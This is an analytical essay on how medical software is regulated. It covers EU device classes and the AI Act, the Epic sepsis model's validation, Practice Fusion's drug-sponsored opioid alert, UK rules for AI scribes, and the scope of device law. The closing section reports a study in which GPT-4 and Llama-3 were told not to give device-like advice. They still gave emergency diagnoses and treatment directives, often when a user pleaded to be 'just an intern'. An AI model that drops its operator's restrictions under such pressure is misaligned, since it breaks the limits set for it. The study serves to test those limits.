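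In *No, Telemedicine Software Is Not Class IIa Under The MDR* (Eidel, 2024), the consultant Oliver Eidel also rejects the ruling. He writes that companies could still bring Class I software to market in Hamburg, but probably not in Berlin, and suggests that Hamburg's authority may have too few staff to check. This is one consultant's impression, but if it is right, a manufacturer's chance of keeping a Class I declaration depends partly on where its office is.

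DocCheck reported that the app remained available after the injunction, self-certified as Class I for "improving patient management". One of the company's founders stressed that the case concerned competition law and that no service had to stop. The injunction applied to the stated purpose of examining skin changes, so a maker could try to avoid such an order by stating a different purpose, even if patients still photographed their skin and doctors still looked at the pictures.

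The case also shows that competitors are more likely than patients to notice under-classification. A company that has paid for a Class IIa certificate loses customers to a rival that has not, and it knows the market well enough to see why, whereas a patient who gets a poor diagnosis has no reason to look up the app's risk class. German competitors may try the same kind of claim against AI providers that misuse the Article 6(3) exemption, although no court has yet ruled on one. Such claims would not work in a market where every competitor has chosen the same low class.

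### Device class and Article 6(1) of the AI Act

A low device class also keeps AI software out of the AI Act's high-risk rules, because Article 6(1) depends on how device law classifies the software. Software in Class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body and can therefore be high-risk, while ordinary Class I software cannot be high-risk by this route.

Suppose the Hamburg app used an AI model to sort skin photographs by urgency. If it were in Class IIa, a notified body would assess it as a device, and from August 2028 it would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. If its maker declared it as Class I, it would avoid both. The maker would not have to write the assessment or make the register entry required for an Article 6(3) exemption, because it would not be claiming one.

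Annex III is a separate route to high-risk status, so a Class I program could still be high-risk if it is used for a health purpose listed there, such as triaging emergency patients.

Class I still exempts makers from less than Article 6(3) or the American exclusion does. COCIR points out that the general safety and performance requirements apply to medical software of every class. A Class I maker can sell its product without anyone checking its work first, but it has to evaluate the product clinically, keep a technical file and report serious incidents. An American maker of excluded software has none of these duties.

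The transition periods of the two laws also overlap. An older symptom checker that uses AI can remain on sale under its Class I declaration until the end of 2028. If its maker lawfully sold it before August 2028 and does not significantly change its design, the AI Act's protection for existing systems could exempt it from the high-risk requirements even after a notified body certifies it as Class IIa.

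### The proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of device law that would lower the class of some software. Under the new Rule 11, software would start in Class I and move to a higher class depending on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software informs or drives clinical management. The international regulators' older scheme for medical software uses the same criteria.

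Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the aim was to match classes to clinical risk and keep software with little effect on patients out of high classes. She also admitted that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

The text probably means the classes in the first three columns of the table below. The last two columns show the alternative that COCIR published in April 2026, which is based on whether a health professional oversees the output.

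| Patient's situation | Commission: diagnoses or treats | Commission: drives | Commission: informs | COCIR: no oversight | COCIR: oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa | III | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa | IIb | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I | I | I |

The Commission's wording may not produce this result. It puts software for a disease "in a non-serious situation" in Class IIa, whether or not the software diagnoses or treats. When several parts of a rule apply, device law puts the software in the highest class. COCIR therefore argues that the proposal leaves no room for Class I. By the same logic, all software for critical situations with a risk of death would be in Class III, even if it only informs the doctor.

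Law firms have read the proposal differently. In *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*, A&O Shearman expects that it could put significantly more software in Class I. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie describes the end of notified-body assessment as the main benefit for devices that move to a lower class. The proposal needs redrafting if lawyers disagree about whether it would expand Class I or eliminate it.

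Checks would also become lighter for software that stays in Class IIa or IIb. A notified body would assess the technical documentation of only one representative product from a group or even from a manufacturer's whole portfolio. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Surveillance audits could happen every two years instead of every year if there are no safety concerns, and manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents. Under the proposal, the European Medicines Agency would also help national authorities agree on classification, which might reduce differences like the one Eidel describes between Hamburg and Berlin.

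### Moving devices to Section B

The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. High-risk AI in Section A products must meet the Act's full requirements. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, and they do not include those requirements.

AI devices that need a notified body would keep the label "high-risk", but most of the duties that go with it would no longer apply directly. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says those duties would apply only if the Commission adopted further acts. An AI program that guides stroke treatment could then be subject to fewer direct duties under the AI Act than a tool that ranks job applicants, though the stroke program would still need clinical evidence and a notified body's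 certificate under device law.

The trade association MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the move avoids duplicate checks without reducing oversight. Its example is AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the maker to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety, so in the association's view a second assessment of the AI component would add no meaningful safety check. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents digital technology companies, also supports the move.

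Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes it. The organisation warns that AI devices would be called high-risk but carry no meaningful high-risk obligations, and it does not believe copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would close the gap. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) wants the current regime to continue and points out that the AI Act already simplifies the rules for devices.

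The doctors' argument weakens the industry's complaint about duplication. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that manufacturers may add AI-specific risks to their existing risk and quality management systems and comply with both laws within a single framework. The AI Act does not require a second, separate process, which MedTech Europe is right to consider wasteful. If the problem is that notified bodies or standards are not ready, more time would solve it without removing the requirements.

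The European Parliament supported the move in a vote on 26 March 2026, during the negotiations on the AI Act amendments, according to Medical Device Network. The final regulation of July 2026 only delayed the rules for devices. Manufacturers still have to comply with both laws, as Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) observed when the legislators reached agreement in May.

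The December proposal could still lead to the move. Parliament's public health committee has approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text.

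### Whether software should move down

There is a good case for changing the 2017 rules. The European Commission's evaluation found that they had made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. Makers could not predict how long certification would take, and some innovative and niche products had become harder to obtain. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry. Europe, including some countries outside the EU, has more than 38,000 medical technology companies but only 51 notified bodies for this Regulation, or about 750 companies per body, although many of them make only Class I products. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also describes costs, bottlenecks and delayed access to devices.

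Osborne Clarke reports that the evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification" of software that contributes only indirectly to a decision or has limited impact on patients. The eczema program from the Rule 11 table may be an example, because a wrong cream for mild eczema rarely does lasting harm. If its maker spends two years waiting for a certificate, or gives up, patients lose a useful product for little gain in safety. The Commission estimates that its proposal as a whole would save more than €3 billion a year. In *Proposal for a Regulation*, the EESC, an EU advisory body, welcomes simplification but insists that certification become more predictable and consistent between countries.

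The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because of timing and because it saw no viable alternatives. In October 2024, the centre-left group in Parliament had called for a thorough assessment before any revision (S&D Group's *S&Ds*). It is fair to criticise the lack of an impact assessment. An evaluation shows how existing rules have worked, but legislators also need to know how many programs would lose their outside check and how often such checks now find serious faults.

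COCIR, an industry association, objects more specifically that makers would remain free to describe their software as "informing" clinical management, so two programs that do the same thing could end up in different classes. The choice of verb matters little under the current rule, but if the new rule works as the Commission seems to intend, describing the dose program as "informing" would move it from Class III to Class IIa for critical patients. For patients with minor conditions, it could remove the need for a notified body.

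COCIR's alternative would base the class on whether a qualified professional reviews the output, and can reject it, before anyone acts on it. COCIR considers this easier to audit than the difference between informing and driving, and wants oversight to be clinically meaningful, not just formal. That would be an improvement if authorities observed doctors at work. But COCIR's draft rule applies to output "intended to be used with" professional oversight, and the maker also states that intention. A company could still move a program for critical patients from Class III to Class IIa by writing that a doctor will review the result, without showing that doctors have time to do so.

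## The Epic Sepsis Model and Practice Fusion's pain alerts

Two American companies, Epic Systems and Practice Fusion, built tools into their patient record software. Both tools left every decision to clinicians. The Epic Sepsis Model warned hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time researchers published a large independent test, which found that it predicted sepsis poorly. Practice Fusion's alert advised doctors on treating patients in pain. An opioid company paid for the alert because it expected doctors to prescribe more of its drugs.

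### Legal status

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 without FDA clearance. The model fitted the device exclusion poorly, at least under the agency's 2017 draft guidance, because few doctors could reproduce a score that a proprietary formula calculates from many measurements. FDA guidance has treated sepsis alarms as devices since 2022, but it is not binding and does not by itself settle whether Epic's model is a device.

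Practice Fusion's record software had a federal certificate, but the certificate did not cover medical advice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary programme in which outside bodies certify that record systems have certain functions, such as exporting a patient's data. Doctors needed certified software to receive some federal incentive payments. Record software had to include decision support to be certified, according to ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*.

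The pain alert's status under device law is less certain. It used information from the patient's record to advise a doctor, as software excluded from the device definition does. But a doctor who didn't know that a drug company had helped write the alert could hardly review the basis for its advice. Prosecutors relied on the law against kickbacks, so they didn't need to establish whether the alert was a device.

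### How the sepsis warning worked

Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. The original version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. Every 15 minutes, the record system gave each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a new score between 0 and 100. When the score passed a threshold, the system alerted staff, who decided whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics.

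Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so a warning could be very valuable if it arrives before the doctor suspects anything, but it adds little once the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on past records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

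The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases in which it gave a warning in time, was 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that were followed by sepsis, was 12%, as the 2026 review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also reports. For 1,000 hospital stays, these rates work out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
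| Alert | 22 | 160 | 182 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 818 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would therefore have to respond to alerts for about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would still get no warning for two-thirds of sepsis cases. Many of the 22 correct alerts would also have given doctors no new information. In the whole study, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, or about 5 in every 1,000 stays.

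These figures depend on the chosen threshold, because a lower one catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The researchers therefore also reported the area under the curve, which does not. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

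### Epic's reply

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

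Timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order raises the patient's score. If a test counts that score as a successful prediction, it credits the model with the doctor's diagnosis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names this predictor and the non-clinical definition of sepsis as possible reasons why Epic's results differed from those of outside researchers.

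The Michigan result came from one health system, and later tests varied widely. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The 2026 study *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model could therefore reach Epic's published range in some settings, but a hospital could not assume the same performance.

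### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, and each hospital could adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and ran the original in the background for comparison. The new version did better on every measure at every site. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

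To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last three columns below are approximate figures per 1,000 encounters, calculated from their results.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 39 | 25 | 110 |
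| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

A false alert here means an encounter in which the score crossed the threshold at least once but sepsis did not follow. The burden on staff could be much heavier, because the score can cross the threshold repeatedly during one encounter. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts per sepsis case. The separate 2026 evaluation of 31,951 hospital stays found a similar pattern, with the new version catching 62% of cases and giving about six false alerts for each correct one.

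The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The results probably also overstate the model's performance somewhat. Its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%, though doctors may recognise many of them without a warning.

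Testing the model while staff were using it may also have biased the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those same orders to identify suspected infection. Some patients may therefore have counted as sepsis cases partly because the alert went off. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after hospitals adopted the new version, which suggests that the effect was small.

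The outside tests may have helped improve the product, since the new version addressed several of the researchers' criticisms. But hospitals were slow to replace the old one. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Sepsis alerts that helped patients

An inaccurate alert may still be useful, because the result also depends on what staff do with it. In 2019, MetroHealth in Cleveland tested alerts from Epic's original model by randomly assigning 598 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which the record displayed a sepsis flag and notified a pharmacist (Tarabichi et al., 2022). Patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks.

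This is better evidence of benefit than any accuracy score, because the trial randomly assigned which patients had the alert. But the trial covered only one emergency department, and the pharmacist may have contributed as much as the model. A hospital that installs the same alert without someone to act on it cannot assume it will get the same result.

Other sepsis tools have also had encouraging results. Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported that mortality among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 17%, after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a model called COMPOSER. They compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall. In a five-hospital study of another sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, mortality was lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That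 comparison is weaker, because patients whose clinicians respond quickly may differ from other patients in ways that also affect survival.

Strict rules on sepsis software can therefore lead to deaths if they delay a good tool by several years. The stronger criticism of the Epic case is that hospitals had no independent evidence to help them tell a good tool from a poor one. A local test before switching on the alerts would have taken months. The software can score patients without sending alerts while researchers compare the scores with what happens to the patients, as the four health systems later did with the old version.

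### The pain alert

Practice Fusion supported itself through drug advertising rather than software sales, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2020). It also sold drug companies influence over the advice in its records. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. This was the first criminal case against an electronic health records vendor.

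Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker. The settlement called the opioid maker only "Pharma Co. X" (Covington, 2020). In return for the money, Practice Fusion created an alert intended to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion promoted the arrangement by promising that extra prescriptions would bring a good return on the investment.

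The government also alleged that drug companies had sponsored 13 other alert arrangements. A sponsor could help choose the medical guidelines behind an alert and decide which patients would trigger it. In some cases it drafted the words the doctor read. The alerts did not always follow accepted medical standards, and the pain alert was inconsistent with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

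Each of these choices can change prescribing without taking the decision away from the doctor. An alert that appears for every patient who reports moderate pain brings opioids to mind in cases where the doctor might not have considered them. If the list of treatments displays extended-release opioids prominently, a busy doctor may assume that the placement follows a guideline. The doctor can still refuse, but has no particular reason to suspect the list. None of this requires complicated software, and a maker could truthfully describe the alert as information for a professional.

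It is uncertain how many extra prescriptions resulted. The Department of Justice says that between 2014 and 2019 doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts, but it gives no number and groups all the sponsored alerts together. Many of those patients would have received the same drug anyway. Estimating the effect would require comparing these doctors with similar doctors who did not see the alerts, or with their own prescribing before the alerts began. The payment is still evidence that both companies expected an effect, since the opioid maker is unlikely to have paid nearly $1 million for an alert it thought doctors would ignore.

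The settlement included about $26 million for the criminal case and about $118.6 million for the civil claims. Practice Fusion admitted the conduct in the criminal case, but the other civil claims remained allegations. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case on conditions, including that an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion used it. Makers of excluded software avoid this kind of prior check, and Practice Fusion faced it only after its alert had reached patients.

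### Whether device review would have caught the faults

Sepsis software can go through FDA review. In April 2024 the agency authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis from blood tests and other patient data. By then, Epic's original model had been in use for about six years. A review would at least have required Epic to submit evidence to someone outside the company, and device law would have required it to report serious injuries that the model might have contributed to.

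The FDA might still have accepted the model. Its reviewers rely largely on studies that the maker provides, and Epic's own analysis, from three health systems, gave an area under the curve of up to 0.83. That analysis would not have shown them how badly the model would perform at a fourth. The reviewers might have objected to the billing codes or to antibiotics as a predictor, as the Michigan researchers later did. If they had accepted the results, hospitals would have installed the same model with more confidence.

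FDA review would probably have been even less likely to catch the problem with the pain alert. A reviewer could have noticed that the alert contradicted federal opioid guidelines, but only by comparing the text of a simple alert with them. The reviewer would not normally have investigated which department of a drug company had paid for it.

According to the Department of Justice, Practice Fusion obtained its certificate by hiding from its certifying body that several versions of its software could not export standard patient summaries as required. It later disabled the feature altogether. An outside body can miss a fault that a maker conceals, even when the fault is as easy to test for as a missing export function.

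### The transparency rule and its withdrawal

In January 2024 the health department introduced a different remedy, requiring vendors to disclose more to their software's users. It did this by changing the certification rules for decision support in record systems (ONC, 2024). Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* calls the duties on predictive algorithms the first of their kind. Certified systems supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals and in 78% of doctors' offices, so the rule could reach tools that the FDA never reviewed.

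From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. People often call this a model card. It covered:

- who developed the tool and who funded it
- what the tool predicts, its intended use and the uses for which it is unsuitable
- the training and test data
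- how the developer validated the tool and how well it performs
- its known risks, and how the developer maintains and monitors it

Vendors had to describe these matters in plain language and apply risk management to the tool. Earlier rules covered a few basic facts about decision support, including its funding source, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Those basic requirements would probably have applied to a simple pain alert, since it did not predict anything. Doctors could have learned from an honest entry that an opioid maker had paid for the advice, but Practice Fusion had a strong reason not to write one.

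A card for the Epic model would have helped in a different way, by giving hospitals good reason to test the model themselves. They would have learned from it that the training data came from three health systems and that the outcome was a billing code. The accuracy figures on the card would presumably have been Epic's own, which were already on the fact sheet and gave hospitals no sign of the Michigan result.

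In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the model card. According to the law firm Reed Smith, its reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The department later added that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside.

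ONC eliminated the model card and the risk management duty anyway in its final rule of October 2026. The rule was milder than the proposal in other respects. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of 34. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the duties formally remained in force in early December.

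The department is right that a model card does little for patients if nobody reads it. Its reliance on the FDA is harder to accept, because the FDA's device rules don't cover software under the device exclusion. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it gives little indication of what the model card cost. From the end of December, a hospital that wants the training data or validation results for an excluded tool will have to ask for them in its purchase contract. A large university hospital may get them, but a small rural one has less bargaining power and fewer staff who could use the information.

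## AI scribes and chatbots offered to clinicians

Makers of AI scribes and clinician chatbots, two newer kinds of product, also claim that their software only assists clinicians. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note. A clinician chatbot answers a doctor's typed questions about diseases, drugs and patients. Both usually depend on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to almost any written request. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of physicians using AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. Those figures include the use of scheduling and documentation tools.

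Epic limited its model to scoring the risk of sepsis. The maker of a language model product has less control over what the product does, because a user can ask for a summary in one sentence and a diagnosis in the next.

### From transcript to test order

Scribes differ in how much they do beyond recording. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists functions including transcribing the conversation, summarising it, attaching clinical codes, drafting letters, filling in the patient's record and suggesting actions such as referrals. To summarise a conversation rather than transcribe it, the software must choose what to leave out, and if it suggests a diagnosis, that may be one nobody in the conversation mentioned.

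Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains when a scribe counts as a medical device in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. A scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to document the consultation and a clinician reviews the result. Such a scribe may suggest codes for conditions that someone named aloud, but it may not deduce a diagnosis. It becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself.

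The British column below follows the MHRA's examples. The other two columns are inferences from Rule 11, the Snitem judgment and the four US criteria, so they are less certain.

| What the scribe does | Great Britain | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Summarises it for the doctor to check | Not a device | Disputable; Class IIa if doctors use it for decisions | Probably not a device |
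| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Device | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device unless it meets all four criteria |
| Orders tests without review | Device | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device |

A scribe's summary is hard to classify in the EU. The Hamburg court put software in Class IIa if its information can influence a doctor's decision, though a maker could argue that a summary only stores what the doctor and patient said. Tandem obtained a Class IIa certificate for its scribe under EU law in May 2026, according to iatroX's *AI Scribe Regulatory Status Tracker 2026 (Living Reference)* (2026).

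Experts also disagree about whether handling structured data makes a scribe a medical device. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* argues that software starts to look like a device once it writes structured data into the record or proposes orders that staff can carry out. The MHRA lets a scribe prepare entries for medication lists and order sets without counting as a device, provided a clinician confirms them.

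### NHS England's warning and the supplier registry

British authorities were stricter a year earlier. In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, issued guidance that transcription probably fell outside medical device law and summarising probably fell within it, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The lawyer Sinclair McAusland writes in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that the MHRA held the same position at the time.

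Many suppliers had not complied. In a letter of 9 June 2025 quoted by Sky News (2025), NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice". The officer warned of risks to patients and data protection, and wrote that the local hospital trust, the general practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using such products, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). Any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I medical device status, as the doctors' committee SSLMCs told its members.

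Suppliers could give themselves Class I status. Great Britain still uses the old EU directive's classes, so the maker of a Class I program declares its own compliance and registers with the MHRA. The consultancy 8fold Governance says that suppliers rushed to write technical files and set up quality systems, and that NHS leaders then questioned how good those controls were.

In October 2025 NHS England announced a national registry of scribe suppliers. To join, a supplier needed Class I status and a current assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital technology, according to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025). The registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, including Microsoft, Heidi Health and Tortus (HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026)), and had 30 by July. NHS England checks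 only whether an application is complete and does not endorse the products. A hospital relying on a listing was therefore relying on the supplier's own account of its compliance, including a self-declared device class.

Few suppliers had claimed device status before the registry opened. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a November 2025 review, searched for scribes available to British clinicians and found 118. Only nine claimed to be Class I devices, and the researchers could definitively find six of those on the MHRA's register. The other 109 were not necessarily under-classified, because the search included scribes that might only transcribe, and 15 of the 118 products turned out not to be accessible to British users. But a general practitioner who wanted to follow the June letter would have had trouble finding a scribe whose device status they could verify.

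### The change of July 2026

The MHRA's July 2026 guidance removed the difficulty by taking most scribes out of device law. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the MHRA and NHS England told hospitals that scribes intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes were not medical devices. The registry now requires MHRA registration only where it applies, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

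A supplier that declared its summarising scribe a Class I device had to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Those duties end if the scribe no longer counts as a device. NHS safety standards still apply to all digital products, so the supplier must assess the clinical risks and the hospital must keep its own safety case and hazard log. English hospitals therefore keep some protection that US law does not provide for excluded software, but they have to check the supplier's work themselves.

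There are sensible reasons for the change. The doctor was at the consultation and can check the summary against what the patient said, whereas a nurse who receives a sepsis score can't recalculate it. Self-declared Class I status also involved little outside scrutiny, so patients lose less than they would have if a notified body had examined these products.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objects that an AI scribe interprets and prioritises information when it summarises. The College considers the software decision support "in all but name" if doctors later base a diagnosis or treatment on the summary. It also fears that regulators will treat similar products differently because of their marketing. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that the policy relies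 on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

The MHRA's examples support the College's point about marketing. A scribe that summarises consultations is not a medical device, but an identical scribe is one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". That maker might also need outside certification, because the MHRA's Class IIa covers products whose makers claim that they support a clinician's diagnostic work. Whatever its regulatory status, either scribe could harm a patient by leaving a symptom out of the note.

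Missing information is also the main weakness in the argument from the doctor's presence. Suppose a patient with a sore knee also mentions chest pain on the stairs, and the summary leaves it out. The note is fluent and correct about the knee, so a busy doctor may not notice the gap. A colleague who reads the record later has no memory of the conversation to compare it with.

NHS England warns that an AI scribe may omit information or record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, and it wants hospitals to audit notes regularly. How often these errors happen matters more than the scribe's legal category, but the official guidance gives no error rate. NHS England lists less paperwork and more time with patients as benefits, but it gives no figures for the time saved and leaves suppliers to provide evidence of real-world benefit for the registry. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026)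 reported on 10 August 2026 that England's health safety investigators had opened an investigation.

Some suppliers had gone further than the new guidance requires. According to iatroX, TORTUS obtained a British Class IIa certificate on 24 June 2026, five weeks before the MHRA published the guidance. The certificate may still be useful if TORTUS wants to offer diagnostic features, or if hospitals prefer a product that someone outside the company has examined.

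### When the user's question decides the function

A doctor's request can determine which function an AI scribe performs, even if the maker wrote only one intended purpose for the product. For example, if a scribe has a text box where doctors can say how they want the note written, a doctor could type "make it shorter" and get documentation, or type "list what else this could be" and get possible diagnoses.

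NHS England warns that users may unintentionally take a scribe beyond its intended purpose in this way, and it requires registered suppliers to add safeguards. The MHRA also expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, but it takes the view that misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves create a new intended purpose. The scribe with the text box could therefore remain outside device law. If its maker added an "insights" button that produced the same list of diagnoses, and mentioned the button in sales material, the scribe would be a device.

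A disclaimer would not stop the product with the button from counting as a medical device. The MHRA rejects general statements such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on websites and in sales presentations. The European Commission takes the same approach to disclaimers in its draft guidelines on the AI Act.

The Commission takes a broader approach to general-purpose systems than British device law, which requires a medical purpose in the maker's own claims. Under the AI Act, a maker that presents its system as broadly applicable without mentioning recruitment may be responsible for recruitment uses. Neither approach deals well with a company that consistently rules out a use it knows to be common, because the company isn't contradicting itself and its customers can discover the use without advertising.

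*Reaching the last mile?* (2026) argues that a health chatbot's role, how actionable its advice is, and whether it offers advice unprompted can decide whether EU device law applies. It cites a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots. None had approval as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia by September 2024, yet 59% were presented as medical experts, for example with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name.

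### A test of models told to avoid device-like advice

A maker might try to solve the problem by instructing the model to stay outside the device definition. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, that it could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and that it would break the rules if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in a time-critical situation. A longer version of the prompt added 48 examples of device and non-device support, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

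The scenarios covered cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. Each began with a request for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and ended with the plea "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". Five runs of each scenario gave 25 responses per model for each type of request and prompt.

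| Share of responses with device-like advice | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency with the intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Even in preventive care, Llama-3 with the short prompt began to display device-like advice in four responses and then replaced it with a refusal.

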